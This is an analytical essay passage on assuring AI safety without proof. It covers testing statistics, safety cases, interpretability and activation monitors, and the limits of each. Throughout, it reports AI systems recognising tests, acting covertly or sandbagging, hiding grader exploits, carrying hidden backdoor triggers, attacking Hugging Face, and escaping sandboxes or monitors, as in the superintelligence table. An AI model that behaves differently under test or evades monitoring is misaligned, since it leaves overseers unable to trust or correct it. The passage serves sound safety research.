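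The first claim is too strong. A thermostat's behaviour also depends on what happens to it, but we can still prove limits on the temperature of the room. The second describes a kind of system that companies haven't built. Bieger and colleagues warned that an AI that learned to read and got access to the internet could acquire vast knowledge, and that its makers should prevent this if they want to avoid a sudden leap in ability. Companies start by training language models on a large part of the text on the internet. They do most of the training on how to behave later, when the models already contain a great deal of information about weapons, fraud and persuasion.

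In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Aydin and colleagues propose changing this order. They compare today's practice of teaching values later to "putting lipstick on a pig". They would instead present the training text as one individual's experiences, with social interaction and simpler material first, so that the model learns good values from the first token. They expect that this would make its knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate.

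*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) provides a little evidence for teaching values in this way. It reports that values taught through documents like those in a model's original training may carry over to new situations better than values taught through sample instructions and answers. But values that are hard to remove are an advantage only if they are the right ones, because a bad disposition caused by a mistake in the early data would also be hard to remove.

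In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) add explicit rules that a computer can check, both while the system is learning and when it chooses what to do. Each rule has a priority. To compare two actions, a program finds the highest priority at which they break different numbers of rules, and picks the action that breaks fewer at that priority. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth breaks the rule about protecting life, which has priority 100, while lying breaks the rule about truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore picks lying, although nobody wrote an exception for attackers.

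In this simple version, an action either breaks a rule or doesn't. A plan that endangers one person and a plan that endangers a million would therefore tie on protecting life. If they also tied on the other important rules, the program could choose the plan that endangers a million because it was better for privacy. Drechsler and Plump say that later versions could account for the size of a risk. A more basic difficulty is that something else has to tell the program which actions endanger life or manipulate people. Drechsler and Plump accept that the program may choose wrongly if this information is wrong.

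### What a child brings with it

Upbringing works as well as it does in people partly because of the dispositions children inherit. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a baby chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. The two had much the same upbringing, and Gua learned to obey many spoken requests, but she never learned to speak. The boy began to copy her calls.

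*Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) points out that researchers usually train networks from random starting weights, while evolution gives animals both innate behaviour and limits on what they can learn. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience, which development unpacks into the brain's first wiring. Baldi and Segerie think this inheritance includes a primitive sense of empathy and an aversion to harming others. They call it the first of several layers of protection against dangerous people, followed by parents, moral principles, laws, the watchfulness of other people, and police and prisons. They say that building empathy into a machine is an open problem.

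A defender of upbringing could answer that a language model doesn't start its moral education from nothing either, because it has already learned from billions of pages written by people with human dispositions and may have picked up something like them. This is plausible, and may help explain why fairly modest training can make models polite and helpful. But people have written about cruelty as well as kindness, and if emergent misalignment comes from a malicious character that the model learned to imitate, it learned that character from the same pages. A model can also imitate a kind person without having a kind person's motives, and it may then not act as a kind person would in a situation that no human has written about.

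Baldi and Segerie see evolution's partial success with people as a hopeful sign for machines. They also admit that neither nature nor nurture has made human intelligence safe, citing wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. Even if developers could give a machine a human child's dispositions and an excellent upbringing, they would still have to make the second prediction about the egg.

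## Assurance without proof from tests, inspection and safety cases

Developers who can't prove that an AI system is safe can still test it, examine its weights, and combine the results in an argument that others can criticise. People rely on similar evidence when they have to decide whom to trust with great power. They can't prove that a person would use it well, so they usually look at how the candidates have behaved so far.

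### What failure-free tests show

If a system has a chance p of failing each of n independent tests, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. When p = 3/n, that chance is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate of a system that has passed all n tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 3 per cent.

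To support a claim of one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. That is feasible for a language model, because computers can run and grade the tests. But one in a million may not be good enough, since a model that receives a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. Suppose the model will answer 100 billion requests in its lifetime, and we want at most one chance in a thousand that any answer causes a catastrophe. The failure rate must then be below 10⁻¹⁴, and showing this would take 3 × 10¹⁴ tests, which is 3,000 times the number of requests the model will ever answer.

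Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical equipment on airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This sounds extreme, but it still allows about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, should expect it to run for another t hours with probability

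t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a period without a failure, the chance of an equally long further period without one is one half. An even chance of a billion more hours without a failure therefore requires first observing a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of their examples, engineers want to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. They more or less have to believe it will run that long before they start testing.

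Finding and repairing faults gets harder too, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the clean record from before the repair no longer fully applies. This is a serious problem for AI models because developers often respond to a failed test by training the model further. Emergent misalignment showed that experts can badly misjudge the effects of a little extra training.

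Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found that it still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect. They wrote that when tests are easy to run, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that grades the results can be trusted.

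### Before and after

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are representative, meaning they contain the same kinds of situation as real use, in the same proportions. A developer who tests a model on three million questions about cooking learns very little about how it responds to someone who wants to make a poison. Developers can make tests more representative by drawing them from real conversations, but they can't do this for a situation that has never happened.

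Yudkowsky and Soares think that the most important situation is of this kind. Their argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After* goes roughly as follows:

1. People can safely learn from a system's failures only before it is able to overpower them.
2. Its good behaviour has to continue after it becomes able to, when people can no longer correct a failure.
3. A real opportunity to take over is a new situation, in which the system may behave differently.
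4. So nobody can thoroughly test a safety method in the conditions that matter most.

One thought experiment involves testing a colleague called Bob for the job of dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave perfectly in the town, where people are watching and can still refuse him the job, but that isn't much evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could test an AI system by trying to convince it that it has a chance to seize power when it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems that are easy enough to fool. A system that has only heard that it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. If researchers had a good theory of how the system thinks, they could try to work out what it would do with real power. But the theory would be based on weaker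 systems, and its first real test would come when failure was already fatal.

An established theory can also fail in new conditions. Newton's laws made very accurate predictions for two centuries, and one of the few signs of error was that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than they predicted. But someone who used them to send a parcel to another star at close to the speed of light would miss. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator would have dared to forbid the launch because of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

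The argument shows that people can't test the final situation directly, but it doesn't show that earlier evidence is worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with robust tools and strong theories sometimes succeed at the first attempt in conditions they couldn't reproduce, as with space probes. They claim that AI researchers have nothing comparable. The argument is also much stronger against trusting a system's motives than against relying on physical limits. For example, a machine that can display only digits can't display a letter, whatever its motives.

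Holden Karnofsky made an earlier version of the argument in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wishes AI safety were like car safety, where engineers crash test cars and learn roughly what will happen on the road. He describes four reasons why it may not be:

- The cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean while he was secretly taking drugs. Training may likewise make a system better at hiding bad behaviour.
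- King Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. A system may behave well only while people have power over it.
- Researchers who test a medicine only on mice may miss how it affects people. Weak systems may be unable to show the behaviour, such as skilful deception, that researchers need to study.
- Nobody knows how to plan for a first meeting with aliens, and AI far beyond human ability may be equally unfamiliar.

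Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass tests and fail in use. The company programmed them to turn on their emissions controls fully only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen because they could test the cars on real roads and could understand the device responsible. There is no safe equivalent of a road test for an AI takeover, and nobody fully understands what happens inside a large network.

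### Models that recognise a test

A system can notice that a situation looks artificial without being superintelligent. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information or secretly doing a task badly. They taught the models to think about rules against such conduct before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent.

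But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited the reasoning to remove this awareness, and less common when they edited it to strengthen the awareness. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. Ordinary training to make a model more capable also made remarks about being tested more frequent.

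The same month, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about one in eight of its conversations with an automated auditor. Such counts include only cases in which a model mentions its suspicion, so the true rate of recognition may be higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In its training guidelines, published the next month, OpenAI asks its researchers to track whether models identify a test and adjust their behaviour.

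Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of three million clean results, only 300,000 are then evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the earlier upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence of that behaviour.

### Learning one step at a time

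People who favour an experimental approach reply that nobody will go straight from a harmless system to an all-powerful one. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, most of what people learn from one should apply to the next. Goertzel argued for this in a post carried by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He was criticising what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", which is that building advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear written argument for it, so he put one together himself:

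1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a system with roughly human values would probably drift away from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its makers started from a provably friendly design, the result will probably be a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

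Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but he doubted the other three. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed many times and already take many forms. He also thought that progress towards the level of a highly intelligent person would be fairly gradual, and that very fast self-improvement was unlikely until a system had obviously reached it. He therefore wanted people to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. People would then know much more than they do now when they decided whether to go further.

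Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, argued that writers such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom often treat arguments that a disaster is possible as if they showed that it is likely. This criticism may be fair, but it doesn't show that a disaster is unlikely, which advance assurance requires. Goertzel admitted that he had no strong sense of how likely a good outcome would be if a system that seemed friendly, but wasn't provably so, began to improve itself very fast.

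In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Sotala raised more practical objections to the Singularity Institute's plan to develop a perfect theory before building the system. They argue that a team that doesn't wait for a theory will probably finish sooner. Even a proven design will need ordinary safety measures, because the proof may contain a mistake and a real system will contain compromises that the proof doesn't cover. Fox would rather have a 40 per cent chance of achieving a measure that works 40 per cent of the time than a 10 per cent chance of perfect safety. On those numbers, his option succeeds 16 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the perfect theory.

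Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he wasn't asking for perfect safety, and that measures which seem to have a 40 per cent chance of working often turn out to have none once someone works through the details. His example was a system that changes itself a billion times. If each change has an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that they survive all the changes is about one in 22,000. A designer satisfied with rough odds may never do this calculation.

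Another commenter suggested using several imperfect defences, because a system is less likely to beat two of them than either one alone. As with two proof checkers, this helps most if the defences fail independently, and they often don't. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

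Companies now follow something like Goertzel's plan, though with much more powerful systems than robot maids. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of its staff began to use a model trained for very long tasks, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI regards this as support for releasing models gradually. The episode does show people learning from a failure they could survive, but it also shows that the tests before release had missed the problem.

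In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was first doing smaller-scale training and evaluations to collect more evidence of alignment. This approach depends on the larger model resembling the smaller ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* warns that relevant abilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale, and emergent misalignment appeared in some large models when small ones showed no sign of it.

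Even if every earlier model was safe, that gives limited confidence in the next one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded n times out of n. Someone who started with no opinion about the method should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh is unsafe. The calculation applies only if the eleventh is the same kind of thing as the others, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

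Small steps help most when bad dispositions appear early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clumsy and impatient, and people learned from them while suffering only bearable harm. A system that wanted power but expected to lose a fight would have a reason to behave well at every step until it expected to win. People would then see a long series of successes followed by a disaster, however small the steps were.

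### Inspecting a network before giving it work

Developers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. A trained network is a file of numbers that can't do anything until someone runs it, so researchers can study it for as long as they like before they give it a task. This only partly answers de Garis, who said that people could discover how such a machine works only by running it, because most inspection does involve running the network. Researchers feed it chosen text and record its internal activity, but they can do this without connecting it to any tools or letting anyone act on its output.

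Inspection can find things that conversation alone might miss. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that grade AI answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But all the teams knew there was something to find. When inspectors find nothing in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether it is sound or their methods have missed something.

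Developers also monitor a network's internal activity while it runs. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI runs classifiers, small programs trained to recognise particular patterns, on a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

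A classifier needs examples to learn from, so it is most useful against kinds of misbehaviour that people already know about. Investigators also learn a lot from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. This evidence could disappear if future models reason less in words or learn that people read their reasoning.

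Inspection may also never be complete. Websites usually store passwords in a scrambled form that lets a computer check a guess but doesn't let anyone work back to the password. A network could store a trigger phrase in the same way. An inspector who found the part that checks for the phrase could reject the network, but might never find out what the phrase was. In 2022 a group of cryptographers proved that, for some simple kinds of network, an attacker can hide even the checking part from anyone with ordinary computing power who reads every weight. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography.

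In those examples someone deliberately hides the trigger, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one. The examples matter more if an untrusted AI system helps build its successor.

Inspection can therefore give developers good reasons to reject a model but much weaker reasons to accept one, since even the tiny transformers that researchers analysed for their compact proofs contained parts nobody could explain.

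### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers can sometimes estimate the chance of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. Suppose a machine rolls six dice and explodes if they all show six. The chance is (1/6)⁶, or one in 46,656, so a few thousand rolls would probably produce no explosion. If we use loaded dice that show six half the time, all six show six in one roll out of 64, which we can measure with a few hundred rolls. Each loaded die is three times as likely to show six as a fair one, so we divide the measured chance by 3⁶, or 729, to get the chance for fair dice, one in 46,656.

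This method is called importance sampling. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried it on language models with at most four layers, estimating the chance that a model would produce a particular token when given randomly generated text. Some of these chances were as low as about one in a billion. They used each model's weights to find inputs that made the token more likely, and got better estimates than ordinary sampling did.

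We could load the dice only because we knew that sixes were dangerous. Wu and Hilton likewise knew which token they were looking for and had an exact description of the random text. A developer who wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe has neither an exact test for a catastrophic output nor a description of every input the model will receive in use.

Another method extrapolates from the worst results in a small test. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic measured how likely a model was to give harmful answers to each of a set of prompts, then used the most dangerous prompts to forecast the worst behaviour that a much larger number of users would encounter. This is similar to estimating the height of a once-in-a-century flood from thirty years of records. The method can give useful warnings before a release, but the forecast fails if the worst cases have a different cause from those in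 the sample, such as a burst dam rather than heavy rain. If a model behaves differently when it has real power, a sample of conversations in which it has none won't reveal that.

### The parts of a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers need a way to combine several. A safety case does this by setting out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Whoever writes one should also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any of the three.

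The claim in a safety case has to be exact, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) stresses. For a lift, the claim might be that it won't fall while carrying up to eight people. The argument is that the cable will hold, and that if it breaks, a brake will stop the lift. The evidence comes from loading the cable and cutting it in a trial.

A defeater can count against the claim directly, for example if an identical lift fell last year. It can cast doubt on the evidence, for example if the gauge used in the load test was faulty. It can also cast doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim, for example if engineers tested a dry cable but the lift shaft is damp. Damp might weaken the brake as well, in which case the cable and brake wouldn't be independent protections. The people who write a safety case should answer each defeater or admit that it remains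 open.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, a condition for continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the documentation should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it, and monitors it. Someone outside the group that wrote the case then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and separately estimating the risk. The training team has to answer this report.

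Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

The dissenting report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of finding defeaters. But its author and the leaders with a veto all work for a company that wants the run to continue. The guidelines would also give auditors and internal oversight bodies access to the case, which may help. OpenAI says it is still putting the guidelines into practice and expects to change them.

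### How Anthropic reaches its verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the August *Risk Report* for the reasoning. The rating had previously been "very low", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. The company became less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

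The *Risk Report* has much the same form as a safety case. Its main claims about misalignment include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they can't do much harm in secret.
- The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that Anthropic hasn't noticed.
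- If a model does have such misalignment, the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last of these is a weak fallback, so the verdict depends heavily on the models being unable to do great harm in secret and on Anthropic not having missed something serious. Four lines of evidence support the claim that it hasn't: experience with earlier models, experiments in which people deliberately trained models badly, a review of how the company trained these particular models, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line of evidence, and "very unlikely" overall.

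Whether the four results add up to this depends on whether they could all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose we start with even odds that a model is sound, and each result is four times as likely if the model is sound as if it isn't. If the results are independent, the odds become 256 to 1. But if a misaligned model would have hidden its aims well enough to produce the same four results, the odds are still even. Anthropic acknowledges much of this risk. Its list of limitations includes tests that models recognise, sudden changes with scale, and the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

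The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence that Claude isn't hiding anything.

### A safety case for a superintelligent system

Suppose a company wants to run a superintelligent system at one site for a year, and claims that this is acceptably unlikely to cause a catastrophe that people can't undo. The case might look like this:

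| Supporting claim | Available evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't cause a catastrophe, even if it tries | Proofs about its sandbox, and weaker models' failed attempts to escape | It finds a route missing from the world model, or persuades someone to let it out |
| It won't try | Tests, inspection of its weights, and the record of earlier models | It recognises tests, or behaves differently when it has a real opportunity |
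| If it tries, people will notice in time and stop it | Trials in which weaker models attempt to do harm without getting caught | It works too fast, or in ways that the monitors don't recognise |
| All this stays true for the whole year | A ban on retraining, with regular inspections | It changes through experience, or helps to build a successor that nobody has examined |

Most of this evidence comes from weaker systems, or from this system when it had no real chance of success. To support the company's claim, the safety case must also assume that the same results will hold for a system that is far more capable than people and has a real chance to succeed. The case has no evidence for this assumption, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't provide it because they would take place in the same conditions.

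Today's developers can partly avoid relying on this premise by arguing that their models aren't capable enough to do great harm in secret. They won't be able to argue this about a superintelligent system, which would presumably be better than people at deception too.

The company could make its safety case depend much less on the system's motives by letting the system output only machine-checked mathematical proofs. But the safety case would then cover only a system that proves theorems, not one that runs laboratories or advises governments. For those uses, the company would have to show that the system won't try to do harm. That would take a theory, which nobody has, of how a system's motives change as it gains ability and power. The theory would also need enough successful predictions behind it for people to trust it in conditions they had never observed.
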